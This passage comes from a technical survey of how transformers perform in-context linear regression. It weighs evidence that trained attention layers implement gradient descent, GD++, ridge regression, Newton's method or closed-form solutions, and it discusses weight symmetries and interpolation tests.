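Every term in the output of linear attention is a product of three token entries, so $f'$ cannot contain the linear term $(C-I)e$, which vanishes only if $C=I$. This argument assumes that the input tokens are fixed, as when experimenters feed $(x_i,y_i)$ directly into the first layer. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) uses this format for stacks of any depth. If the network first multiplies the tokens by a learned embedding matrix, that matrix can absorb $C$, as long as every later layer uses the same $C$. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) accordingly lists rotations and scalings of the residual space among the changes that preserve the function of large pretrained models.

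Henry and colleagues write in their closing remarks that skip connections also break the scaling symmetry. This is true of a factor that one layer passes to the next, but the exchange of $\lambda$ within a layer doesn't change what the layer adds to each token, so it remains a symmetry in every layer. With skip connections, two of the $123$ lost dimensions in the two-layer example remain.

It is unproven whether other symmetries appear. Henry and colleagues expect almost all weights to be unique apart from the known symmetries. Shahverdi and colleagues warn that skip connections make networks less identifiable, for instance because setting a layer to zero changes the effective depth. These statements are compatible because the warning concerns special weights rather than typical ones. For example, if one of two layers adds nothing, the network computes the same function whether that layer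 comes first or last.

### The order of the gradient steps

The idle layer is a gradient step of size zero, and steps of other sizes can trade places too. Let $H=\frac1N\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ and let $w^*$ be a least-squares solution for the prompt. A step of size $\eta_k$ multiplies the distance from $w^*$ by $I-\eta_kH$, so after $K$ steps

$$w_K-w^* = (I-\eta_KH)\cdots(I-\eta_2H)(I-\eta_1H)\,(w_0-w^*).$$

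All the factors are built from the same matrix $H$, so they commute, and reordering the step sizes does not change $w_K$. The table shows this for the running example, with the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, the test input $0.5$ and the initial weight $0$.

| Step sizes | Weight after layer 1 | Labels after layer 1 | Weight after layer 2 | Labels after layer 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
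| 0.1, then 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 and 2.2 | 1.0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2, then 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 and 1.4 | 1.0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 twice | 0.6 | 1.4 and 1.8 | 0.975 | 1.025 and 1.05 | 0.4875 |

The two orders produce the same output at every token for every prompt, noisy or not. But no basis change or rescaling turns one into the other, because their first layers compute different functions. Five different step sizes give $5!=120$ such networks. Averaging the weights of the two orders gives the network in the last row, which computes something else. The interpolation test would therefore show a mismatch between two networks that perform the same gradient descent. The steps claim is ambiguous in the same way, because predictions alone cannot settle whether the weight after the first layer was $0.4$ or $0.8$. Settling that requires measurements inside the network.

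Ahn and colleagues trained three linear layers on prompts of 20 examples with five-dimensional inputs of unequal variances. Each layer learned a step preconditioned by the inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ of the inputs, and the step sizes were about $0.69$, $0.42$ and $1.71$. These steps also commute, because they all combine the same $\Sigma^{-1}$ with the same $H$.

Unequal steps are useful here because prompts differ. A step of size $a$ removes all the error in directions where a prompt's inputs vary $1/a$ times as much as they do on average. The three learned steps do this at ratios of $1.45$, $2.38$ and $0.58$, spread over the range that occurs. Averaging this network with its reversed version gives steps of $1.20$, $0.42$ and $1.20$, which changes the function. At a ratio of $1.7$, the averaged network leaves 31% of the initial distance from the hidden weights, compared with 9% for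 either original, but at a ratio of $1$ it leaves 2%, compared with 13%.

Reordering the layers is no longer exact if their preconditioners are not multiples of one another, or if a layer also changes the inputs. Trained networks change the inputs unless something prevents it.

### GD++

von Oswald and colleagues noticed that trained stacks of $K$ linear layers generally predict better than $K$ steps of plain gradient descent, even with tuned learning rates. They traced the advantage to a variant that they call GD++. Besides the usual update of the labels, every layer changes the inputs of all tokens, including the test token, to

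$$x_j \leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j,\qquad XX^\top=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top .$$

One head can do both. The construction leaves the input block of $W_{PV}$ empty, and GD++ fills it with $-\gamma I$.

The transformation helps because gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. A step small enough for the high-variance directions makes little progress in the others. If $XX^\top$ has the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ in some direction, the transformation changes it to $\lambda_i(1-\gamma\lambda_i)^2$. For example, with $\gamma=1/7$, eigenvalues of $4$ and $1$ both become $36/49\approx0.73$. A single learning rate then suits both directions, so one further step of the right size removes all the remaining error. A trained network must use the same $\gamma$ for every prompt, so it can equalize the eigenvalues only approximately.

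Von Oswald and colleagues read $\gamma$ off the weights of trained networks and found $0.179$, $0.099$, $0.056$ and $0.029$ for prompts of 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples. $\gamma$ falls because the eigenvalues grow with the number of examples. With 25 examples, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue moved towards one as $\gamma$ approached the trained value, then grew rapidly for $\gamma$ above $0.1$. They present this as a heuristic explanation, and the best $\gamma$ they calculated was slightly higher than the trained one.

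In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved that GD++ can be much faster than ordinary gradient descent. With suitable constants, it reaches an error of $\epsilon$ in on the order of $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\epsilon)$ layers, where $\kappa$ measures how unequal the eigenvalues are. A double logarithm is typical of second-order methods such as Newton's, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

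A short calculation shows where the speed comes from. Suppose that an eigenvalue is $m(1+\delta)$, so that it deviates from a common value $m$ by the fraction $\delta$, and choose $\gamma=1/(3m)$. The transformed eigenvalue is

$$\tfrac{4m}{9}\big(1-\tfrac34\delta^2+\tfrac14\delta^3\big).$$

The deviation is now of order $\delta^2$. If each layer has the right $\gamma$, a spread of 20% shrinks to about 3% after one layer and to less than 0.1% after two. This theorem is an existence claim. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves the corresponding existence claim for softmax, that $K$ layers with suitable weights approximate $K$ gradient steps on very long prompts.

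### Two looped layers and five separate ones

von Oswald and colleagues tested trained stacks against GD++ in two settings. In the looped network, they applied one layer twice with the same weights and trained it that way. Its sensitivities resembled those of two plain gradient steps early in training, then moved away as its loss fell below that of plain gradient descent. GD++ with one learning rate and one $\gamma$ matched the trained network closely, on prompts like those in training and on others. The interpolation test succeeded too. After the same correction for $\lambda$ as in the single-layer experiment, averaging the trained products with those of GD++ did not raise the loss. A layer looped ten times gave similar results.

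We learn more about the weights from this outcome than from the single-layer result, because training a looped layer also constrains the rows of $W_{PV}$ that have no effect when the layer is applied only once. Looping also largely limits the ambiguities above, because the network has only one $\lambda$ and all its steps are the same.

The other network had five layers with separate weights, $2{,}420$ in total if each layer had the same square matrices as the single layer. Its predictions and sensitivities agreed almost perfectly with those of GD++ once each step had its own tuned learning rate and $\gamma$, ten numbers in total. Only nine of them can affect the prediction, because no later layer uses the inputs that the fifth layer updates. Tuning so few numbers could not have made GD++ match an arbitrary function of the prompt.

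This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the five-layer network's loss was close to zero, which leaves two methods little room to differ. Prompts unlike those in training are more informative, and on these the match got worse the further they were from the training range. For networks with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues also clipped all token values to between $-10$ and $10$ after every step, in both the trained network and gradient descent, so the losses on extreme prompts level off because of the clipping rather than the algorithm.

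The interpolation test failed for most five-layer networks. Correcting for $\lambda$ was enough for only some random seeds. For the others, the averaged network had a higher loss than the networks it came from. Von Oswald and colleagues attributed this to scalings that influence each other across layers, and left the search for a better correction to future work.

### What is known about the best deep network

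No theorem for several layers identifies the construction as clearly as the one-layer theorems do. Ahn and colleagues impose much of the pattern in advance. In their restricted networks, each layer has a free matrix $A_k$ that acts as a preconditioner, and the entries that would let labels influence the scores are zero. For two such layers with symmetric $A_k$ and standard Gaussian inputs, they prove that diagonal matrices attain the lowest possible loss. With diagonal matrices, each coordinate has its own step size in each layer, but the theorem does not establish whether these sizes are equal across coordinates.

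For any number of layers, they take inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ and hidden weights with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, and consider networks in which every $A_k$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. They show that training can reduce the loss within this family at least as fast as gradient flow does in the larger space. Because the loss cannot fall below zero, the family must contain points where the gradient is zero or arbitrarily small. If the layers may also transform the inputs, the same argument works for the family in which each transformation is a multiple of the identity. When $\Sigma=I$, the resulting algorithm is GD++ up to the step sizes.

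A point with zero gradient may be a minimum or a saddle, and Ahn and colleagues do not claim to have found the global minimum. They point to their experiments, in which the loss of three-layer networks came close to zero. A loss near zero shows that nothing much better exists, but not that the weights are unique. For plain preconditioned steps they are not unique, because every reordering of the steps has the same loss. The experiments also trained only the free matrices, so they cannot show that unrestricted training would produce the zeros. Mahankali and colleagues likewise describe the results as holding for "certain restricted parameterizations".

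When Ahn and colleagues let the layers transform the inputs, the matrices $A_k$ grew from the first layer to the last. They attribute this to better-conditioned inputs in later layers, which allow longer steps. So the order of the steps is informative in GD++ in a way that it isn't in plain gradient descent.

Some of what deep networks have in common with gradient descent follows from the architecture alone. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that after any number of linear layers, whatever their weights, the label position of the test token equals $-w^\top x_{\text{test}}$ for a vector $w$ that depends only on the examples. So even a network with random weights has an implicit linear model at every layer, and only the particular sequence of vectors $w$ across layers can be evidence of gradient descent.

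The task also matters. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained networks of one to seven layers on prompts whose labels had different, unknown amounts of noise. GD++ did poorly because it behaved as if the noise were the same in every prompt. From three layers on, networks with unrestricted matrices and networks restricted to diagonal matrices both did much better. A diagonal layer depends on its heads only through four sums, which respectively control the change of inputs, the gradient step, a rescaling of the labels and an influence of the labels on the inputs. GD++ uses only the first two. The rescaling can shrink predictions when labels are large, and the influence of labels on inputs can shorten later steps when there is more noise.

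The unrestricted and diagonal networks often reached nearly the same loss, but Vladymyrov and colleagues believe they compute different functions. When the training noise had a standard deviation of either $1$ or $3$, the unrestricted networks had lower error at those two levels, while the diagonal networks had lower error at levels not used in training.

### What the failed interpolation shows

Von Oswald and colleagues' explanation of the five-layer failure cannot be exactly right, because with residual connections and fixed input tokens, no rescaling can move from one layer to the next without changing the function, and correcting each layer separately removes every $\lambda$. But a change in one layer's $\gamma$ can be approximately offset by the next layer's learning rate. In the running example $XX^\top=5$, so a layer with $\gamma=0.1$ halves all the inputs, and the next layer needs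 four times the learning rate to make the same change to the labels. That factor depends on the prompt's inputs. With many examples per prompt, $XX^\top$ varies little and the offset is nearly exact, but these prompts had only ten examples.

The setup of the comparison may also have contributed, because the ten parameters of GD++ were tuned for performance rather than matched to the trained network layer by layer. Tuning could divide the work among the five steps differently from training and still reach almost the same loss. For plain gradient descent, reordering the steps gives 120 equivalent divisions. For GD++, the reorderings are not exactly equivalent, but they may be nearly so where $\gamma$ is small.

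Experience with larger models also suggests suspecting the symmetry correction first when interpolation fails. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), interpolation typically fails on the raw weights of two networks and often works once researchers account for symmetries. Theus and colleagues found low-loss paths between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models only after they allowed a broader class of symmetries than reorderings of neurons, so in both cases the earlier failures came from poor alignment.

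If averaging succeeds, the two sets of weights are very probably equivalent, since unrelated weights rarely average to a good network. If it fails, they may still be equivalent, as the two orders of the same gradient steps show. The failure therefore does not refute the function claim for five layers, but for every seed on which the test failed, it does refute the specific weights claim that the trained layers equal those of the fitted GD++ up to one factor per layer. It is reasonable to conjecture that a better correction would succeed, but this gives no prediction until somebody specifies the correction. Nobody seems to have published one for deep linear attention trained on regression, although methods for aligning much larger transformers now exist.

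## Which other algorithms give the same predictions as gradient descent?

A network that matches gradient descent on every prompt may not be implementing it, because other methods make the same predictions. Some agree with gradient descent exactly. Others agree only on the kind of prompt that researchers usually train and test on, so a comparison that uses only those prompts can't distinguish them from gradient descent.

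### One step, read in three ways

The prediction after one gradient step from zero is a product of three factors, and the brackets can go in two places:

$$\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big)\,x_{\text{test}} \;=\; \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,\big(x_i^\top x_{\text{test}}\big).$$

The bracket on the left is the updated weight matrix and also an outer-product memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. Adding $y_ix_i^\top$ stores the label $y_i$ under the key $x_i$, and multiplying the matrix by a key retrieves the label. If the keys are perpendicular unit vectors, reading with $x_i$ returns $y_i$ scaled by $\eta/N$. If the keys are not perpendicular, the stored pairs interfere. In the running example, with the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ and learning rate $0.2$, reading with the first key returns $0.8$, of which only $0.2$ comes from the first pair. The right side is von Oswald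 and colleagues' kernel-smoothing interpretation, which weights labels by similarity.

The phrase "fast weight programmers", which Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber applied to linear transformers in 2021, comes from the memory reading. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, trace the link with gradient descent to a 1964 work and to Irie and co-authors (2022). The link isn't restricted to squared error. For any loss, a gradient step on a linear model with weights $W_0$ adds to them the outer product of an error signal $e_i$ and the input $x_i$ for each example. The updated model therefore predicts $W_0x_{\text{test}}$ plus the output of linear attention with the $e_i$ as values, the $x_i$ as keys and $x_{\text{test}}$ as the query.

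As with gradient steps and kernel smoothing earlier, the argument for treating all three as one computation is that only the order of multiplication differs. With the same weights, a layer can either build up the matrix as examples arrive or keep all the examples and score them at the end. Both methods give the same prediction but use different amounts of computing resources.

The gradient descent, memory and kernel readings become rival hypotheses only when somebody specifies what a second layer or a normalization should do. A second gradient step works on the errors that remain, so the weight in the running example goes from $0.8$ to $1.2$ and then to $1.4$, approaching the least-squares weight of $1.6$. A memory that writes the same pairs again goes from $0.8$ to $1.6$ and then to $2.4$. At the test input $0.5$, a kernel smoother that divides by the total similarity predicts $4/1.5\approx2.67$,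 while the gradient step predicts $0.4$.

Ren and Liu go further and show that a softmax attention layer with any weights performs one gradient step on what they call a dual model, $f(x)=W\phi(x)$. Here $\phi$ is a transformation whose inner products equal the exponentials in softmax. With keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_i v_i^\top W\phi(k_i),$$

where $D$ is the softmax denominator. The theorem places no condition on the weights, so it also holds for an untrained layer with random ones and can't help to decide what training has found. The loss is built to fit the layer. It is linear in $W$ and has no minimum, and $D$ depends on the query although Ren and Liu treat it as a constant. Von Oswald and colleagues' claim has more content because they fix the loss in advance, as squared error on the prompt's labels, and a trained layer can fail to reduce that.

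### What the other candidates have in common

With more than one layer, the rivals include many gradient steps, ridge regression, Bayesian estimation and Newton-type methods. Most of them work with the same two quantities, $S=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ and $r=\sum_i y_ix_i$, and differ only in how they approximate the division of $r$ by $S$. Take a direction (an eigenvector of $S$) in which the prompt's inputs have mean square $h$. Each method recovers some fraction of the least-squares weight in that direction. For $K$ gradient steps from zero and for ridge regression with penalty $\rho$, the fractions are

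$$1-(1-\eta h)^K \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{h}{h+\rho/N}.$$

The Bayesian estimator needs no formula of its own here. If the hidden weights are Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$ and the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable weights minimize

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w^\top x_i)^2+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2 .$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ turns this into the ridge objective with $\rho=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. For a Gaussian, the most probable weights are also the mean weights, which minimize expected squared error. So Bayesian and ridge regression make identical predictions here, and the Bayesian argument only determines the right penalty.

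As the noise goes to zero, ridge regression with that penalty approaches least squares. Gradient descent also approaches least squares as the number of steps grows, if the learning rate is small enough. This holds even with fewer examples than dimensions, when many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly. When gradient descent starts from zero, each step adds a combination of the inputs to the weights, so it converges to the shortest of these vectors, which is also the limit of ridge regression. A network that matches least squares on noiseless prompts could therefore be using any of the three algorithms.

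Before that limit, the candidates differ in how much they recover in each direction. In the table, each method's constants are set so that it recovers 90% where $h=1$. The last row shows the Newton method that Fu and colleagues compared with transformers, as described below.

| | $h=0.2$ | $h=1$ | $h=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 18% | 90% | 180% |
| Four gradient steps | 31% | 90% | 100% |
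| Ridge regression | 64% | 90% | 95% |
| Two Newton iterations | 7% | 90% | 68% |

If the inputs have unit variance in all directions and the prompt is very long, $h$ is close to one everywhere, so a comparison of predictions covers only the middle column. Three kinds of prompt distinguish the candidate algorithms.

- Inputs with unequal variances spread $h$ directly.
- Short prompts spread it by chance. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, $h$ ranges from roughly $0.09$ to $2.9$, even though all the variances are equal.
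- A change of scale works with as little as one example. Doubling both the input and the label leaves the least-squares weights as they were, but quadruples the weights after one gradient step.

Noise separates least squares from ridge regression, because least squares fits the noise in directions where $h$ is small. Doubling all the labels separates ridge regression with a fixed penalty from an estimator that infers the noise level from the prompt. The fixed-penalty prediction doubles exactly, as it does for every method in the table, but the other estimator's prediction generally does not.

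### Comparing predictions: Akyürek and colleagues

*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2023) compared trained transformers with textbook methods using two measures. The squared prediction difference is the average of $(A_1(x')-A_2(x'))^2$ over prompts and test inputs $x'$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two predictors. The implicit linear weight difference is the squared distance between the weight vectors of two linear models, each fitted to one predictor's outputs on many test inputs. If both predictors are linear and the test inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the measures agree, because the average of $\big((w_1-w_2)^\top x'\big)^2$ is then $\|w_1-w_2\|^2$. For such inputs, the second measure adds information only if a network is nonlinear in the test input, as softmax networks can be.

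Their main network had 16 layers with softmax, feed-forward blocks and layer normalization, and they trained it on noiseless prompts with eight-dimensional inputs. Its predictions agreed with least squares to within a squared difference of $0.01$ for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, they consistently matched those of the shortest weight vector that fits the examples. Ridge regression with penalty $0.1$, nearest-neighbour averages and gradient descent all matched the network less closely. But they tested gradient descent only with a single step over the whole prompt or one pass through the examples one at a time. Many steps would lead to least squares, so the result is evidence against these short runs but not against gradient descent in general.

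In the next experiment they added noise to the labels and varied the ratio $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The best-fitting ridge penalty followed the ratio. At a ratio of $4/9$, the squared difference on prompts with too few examples was $6.1\times10^{-5}$ for ridge regression with penalty $4/9$ and $4.1\times10^{-3}$ for least squares, nearly 70 times as much. This close match mainly shows that training succeeded, because the Bayesian prediction has the lowest possible loss and any network that trains well enough must approach it, however the network computes its predictions.

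Smaller networks can't reach the optimum, and their errors might be more informative. On noiseless prompts, one gradient step was the closest match for networks with one layer, but still a poor one. Ridge regression was closest for two to four layers, and least squares for eight or more. Akyürek and colleagues call these changes algorithmic phase transitions. These transitions depend on the list of candidates, which did not include two or four gradient steps. A few steps shrink the weights much as a ridge penalty does. In the running example, two steps with rate $0.2$ give the weight $1.2$, and so does ridge regression with penalty $5/3$, since $8/(5+5/3)=1.2$. The ridge phase might therefore be an early stage of an iterative method that reaches least squares in deeper networks.

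Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can do ridge regression by updating the inverse matrix one example at a time (a Sherman–Morrison update), but their construction stores a full matrix in each token, so the token length grows with the square of the input dimension. The trained networks began to behave like ridge regression at a token length of 16 for eight-dimensional inputs and 32 for sixteen-dimensional ones. These lengths are proportional to the input dimension, which suggests that the networks do not use this construction. Akyürek and colleagues recognized that matching predictions do not establish the mechanism, and then looked for intermediate quantities in the hidden states.

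### Newton's method and the number of steps per layer

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that transformers learn a second-order method, one that also uses the curvature of the loss (here $S$). Their main comparison is the iterative Newton method, which improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S$:

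$$M_0=\alpha S,\qquad M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_k\,r .$$

Substituting the update gives $I-M_{k+1}S=(I-M_kS)^2$. Each iteration squares the remaining error, so after $k$ iterations the error is $(I-\alpha S^2)^{2^k}$. Each step of gradient descent preconditioned by $S$ multiplies the error by $I-\alpha S^2$, so $k$ Newton iterations produce exactly the same weights as $2^k$ of these steps from zero. In the running example $S=5$ is a number, so the preconditioner only changes the learning rate. With $\alpha=0.02$, $k$ Newton iterations give the same weights as $2^k$ steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate $0.2$.

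| Newton iterations | Weight | Gradient steps that give the same weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.594 | 8 |

(Fu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $2$ divided by the largest eigenvalue of $S^2$. That is the boundary value at which the corresponding direction stops converging, so $\alpha$ has to be slightly smaller.)

A single set of predictions therefore can't distinguish the two methods, but they differ in how fast they advance from layer to layer. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. Newton's method has the much faster double-logarithmic rate already described for GD++.

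Fu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer on noiseless prompts of up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. They then froze it and trained a separate read-out for each layer to get a prediction from that layer. For each layer, they found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient steps that gave errors most similar to the layer's, measured by the cosine between the error vectors. From layer 3 to layer 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The fitted weight vectors showed the same trends.

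The exponential trend isn't much additional evidence, because any method that converges at the same rate as Newton's method must look exponential when measured in gradient steps. The similarities at the best match, $0.991$ for Newton's method and $0.957$ for gradient descent, are also weak evidence, because both methods converge to the least-squares solution. The measure can still separate methods that use the examples differently. Gradient descent on one example at a time was the closest match for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads the prompt sequentially ($0.954$), but the worst match for the transformer ($0.806$).

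Ill-conditioned prompts give stronger evidence. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with half the input variances at 100 and half at 1, in directions newly drawn for every prompt, so that no fixed preconditioner could equalize them. The network performed like about 21 Newton iterations, as it had with equal variances, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. If the function claim means one plain gradient step per layer, it fails for these networks, because they have only 12 layers.

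The trained networks don't necessarily run Newton's method. BFGS, another method that builds up an estimate of the curvature, shows the same linear trend, and Fu and colleagues claim only that their networks approximate some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can perform $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers. With 12 layers, this construction performs only four iterations, while the trained network matched 21, so the construction can't explain what that network does. A stack of single-layer linear attention blocks couldn't perform three exact iterations per layer, because each layer at most triples the degree of the polynomial that the network computes. Each Newton iteration roughly doubles the degree, which allows about $1.6$ iterations per layer. The trained networks could exceed this limit because they have softmax and feed-forward blocks, or because they only approximate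 the iterations.

The disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they compared their deeper networks with GD++, which can converge as fast as Newton's method. Fu and colleagues mention this in a footnote and count it in favour of their own claim. GD++ can be called a corrected gradient method or a second-order method, and the difference is only one of vocabulary. Existence results can't settle the disagreement, since linear attention can express both kinds of method. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two linear attention layers suffice for one Newton step of matrix inversion.

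### Division in two layers

Gradient descent and Newton's method need only multiplication and addition. Layer normalization lets a network divide directly, because it subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) uses this to construct a network that computes the exact least-squares solution with two layers of linear attention, two heads and tokens of length four.

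The task is to fit a line with an intercept. If $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, $V$ the variance of the inputs and $C$ their covariance with the labels, the prediction at the test input $u$ is

$$\bar y+\frac{C}{V}\,(u-\bar x).$$

The first layer subtracts the averages. The second puts $V$ and $-V$ into two entries of the test token and plus and minus a very small multiple of $C(u-\bar x)$ into the other two. These four entries have mean zero and a standard deviation of almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$, because the first two are much larger than the others. Normalization divides by this standard deviation, so the small entries become multiples of $C(u-\bar x)/V$, which the read-out scales back up. On the running prompt, $V$ and $C$ are both $0.25$, so the slope is $1$ and the prediction at $0.5$ is $2.5-1=1.5$.

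Hagiwara trained ten such networks on prompts of 50 examples, with the least-squares prediction itself as the target and a penalty that pushes unneeded output weights to zero. If a network divides by $V$ in this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second normalization should vary with $1/V$ from prompt to prompt. The correlation between these two quantities exceeded $0.9$ in two of the ten runs. One of those two had the lowest error, $0.000058$, but two other runs reached errors below $0.0001$ with correlations of only $0.35$ and $0.46$. The earlier study, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, also found a correlation above $0.9$ in two of ten runs, but the run with the lowest error had a correlation of $0.51$. Hagiwara concludes that another way of computing the solution must exist.

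For the best run of the later study, Hagiwara regressed the network's output on ten candidate terms. The three terms of the least-squares formula received coefficients within $0.3\%$ of $1$, $1$ and $-1$, and the other coefficients were close to zero. This shows that the network computes the formula it was trained to compute, but not how. The breakdown by token is more informative about the method, because the test token contributes $0.72\,\bar y/V$, which is not in the formula, and the example tokens contribute $-0.72\,\bar y/V$, which cancels it. Hagiwara attributes this difference from the construction to the non-uniqueness of linear attention. A freedom like the one that lets heads cancel would explain the difference, but it also makes it harder to conclude that the network uses this construction rather than a related one.

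Gradient descent on the slope, with the averages already removed, had an error of $0.043$ after one step and $0.000061$ after four, the latter about the same as the trained network's. Predictions on these prompts therefore can't distinguish four gradient steps from the exact formula. Hagiwara argues against gradient descent on the grounds that four steps probably don't fit into two layers of this size, as the earlier study needed three layers for two steps. This argument rests on a failed attempt at a construction, not a proof of impossibility. Hagiwara also suggests that the networks may have learned the closed form *because* they were too small for gradient descent, and that larger ones might learn gradient descent instead. The result can't be assumed to hold for deep networks without testing them.

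The training prompts also made it easy to predict well without division. The variance $V$ of 50 standard normal inputs is usually within about 20% of one, so a single step with a constant rate already removes about 96% of the squared error in the slope. Prompts with twice the spread would be a better test, because they raise $V$ to about four, where gradient descent with the same constant rate diverges but the exact formula still holds. Both studies drew their test examples from the training distribution.

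### A teacher that the layer does not copy

In all these experiments, researchers had to guess which algorithm training had produced. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) makes gradient descent the training target and proves that a softmax layer learns a different algorithm.

Their task is classification with labels $y_i=\pm1$. The example tokens hold $z_i=y_ix_i$, and a last token holds a weight vector $\theta$, which the layer has to improve. The loss on the prompt is $L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}$. If the layer scores example $i$ by $-\theta^\top z_i$ and uses $z_i$ as its value, softmax attention outputs

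$$\frac{\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}\,z_i}{\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}=-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} .$$

This is exactly a step of the version of normalized gradient descent that divides the gradient by the loss. The softmax denominator again acts as an adaptive learning rate. That term is justified here because the query is the current weight vector, not a test input, so the same updated model is used for every test point.

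Zhang and Cao then train one layer to reproduce a plain gradient step, $\theta-\alpha\nabla L(\theta)$, on Gaussian inputs of variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. Starting from zero weights and with enough examples per prompt, training converges to the normalized step, with a learning rate close to $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The two steps nearly match on training prompts because, in high dimensions, a random starting vector is nearly perpendicular to the true one, which makes the loss close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. Dividing by the loss therefore nearly cancels the extra factor in the learning rate.

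Plain gradient descent and the normalized version give different predictions away from such starting points. With $\sigma=1$, the loss at the start is about $1.65$. If $\theta$ improves until the loss is $0.165$, the layer's step is ten times as long as the teacher's would be. Looping the trained layer reveals the difference, because plain gradient descent slows down as the loss falls and the normalized version does not.

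Zhang and Cao take their theorem to suggest that transformers are not merely imitators and may discover mechanisms of their own. Their proof better supports a more modest reading, that the layer comes as close to gradient descent as its architecture allows. A single softmax head always divides by its denominator, and Zhang and Cao note that the layer cannot reach zero training error on this target. On typical training prompts, its output differs little from that of gradient descent.

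## Which comparisons do not depend on the choice of weights, and what does each show?

For attention layers, the distance between the trained weights and the construction's weights is a poor measure of whether the two layers compute the same function. In the running example, with the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ and the test input $0.5$, the construction's four matrices together have a norm of $1.74$ (the square root of the sum of all squared entries). Multiplying $W_K$ by $10$ and dividing $W_Q$ by $10$ moves the weights by $9.04$ without changing the function the layer computes. If we set $P$ to zero instead, the weights move by only $0.14$, but the layer now predicts zero on every prompt.

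A good comparison ignores every change of weights that preserves the function, and no other change. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) treat these as separate requirements in *Interfaces and Modules*. They built a network that takes other networks' weights as input, and proved that every reordering of hidden coordinates on their list of symmetries preserves the function. They acknowledge that the list leaves out the continuous symmetries of attention. A comparison that relies on it can therefore make equivalent layers look different. They also found that an earlier encoding of attention layers treated some reorderings as harmless although they change the function. This error can make layers that behave differently look the same.

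### Products, scalars and matched heads

Comparing the products $W_{KQ}$ and $W_{PV}$ instead of the four separate matrices removes the effect of any invertible matrix inserted between keys and queries or between values and output projection. This assumes that the key and query matrices affect the output only through $W_{KQ}$, which is false with rotary position encodings. These encodings insert a rotation between key and query that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Tran and colleagues show that an invertible matrix $C$ inserted between keys and queries then preserves the function only if it consists of $2\times2$ blocks, each a rotation times a scale. For keys with 64 entries, these matrices form a 64-dimensional family, compared with 4,096 dimensions without rotary encodings. Two heads with the same $W_{KQ}$ can therefore compute different functions, and comparing their products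 would give a false match.

One could also compare the separate matrices in a standard, or canonical, form, but this form is unstable near the construction. The singular value decomposition writes $W_{KQ}$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular unit columns and $\Sigma$ is diagonal, so a natural choice would be $W_K=\Sigma^{1/2}U^\top$ and $W_Q=\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$. This choice is unique up to order and signs only if the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ all differ. In the construction, the nonzero entries are all equal, so any rotation gives an equally valid form. In a layer trained to near the construction, tiny errors would determine the rotation, and two almost identical layers could end up with very different canonical matrices even though their products are almost the same.

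For a linear head, the factor $\lambda$ remains. The correction that von Oswald and colleagues used divides by the mean of the diagonal of $W_{KQ}$, but that mean is zero in the swapped layer of the scalar example. Scaling both products to the same norm avoids the division by zero but does not determine the sign of $\lambda$. A cleaner solution is to multiply every entry of $W_{PV}$ by every entry of $W_{KQ}$ and compare the resulting tables, in which $\lambda$ cancels.

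With several heads, we also have to decide which head to compare with which. Theus and colleagues assign to each pair of heads, one from each network, the cost

$$\big\|W_{KQ}-W_{KQ}'\big\|^2+\big\|W_{PV}-W_{PV}'\big\|^2$$

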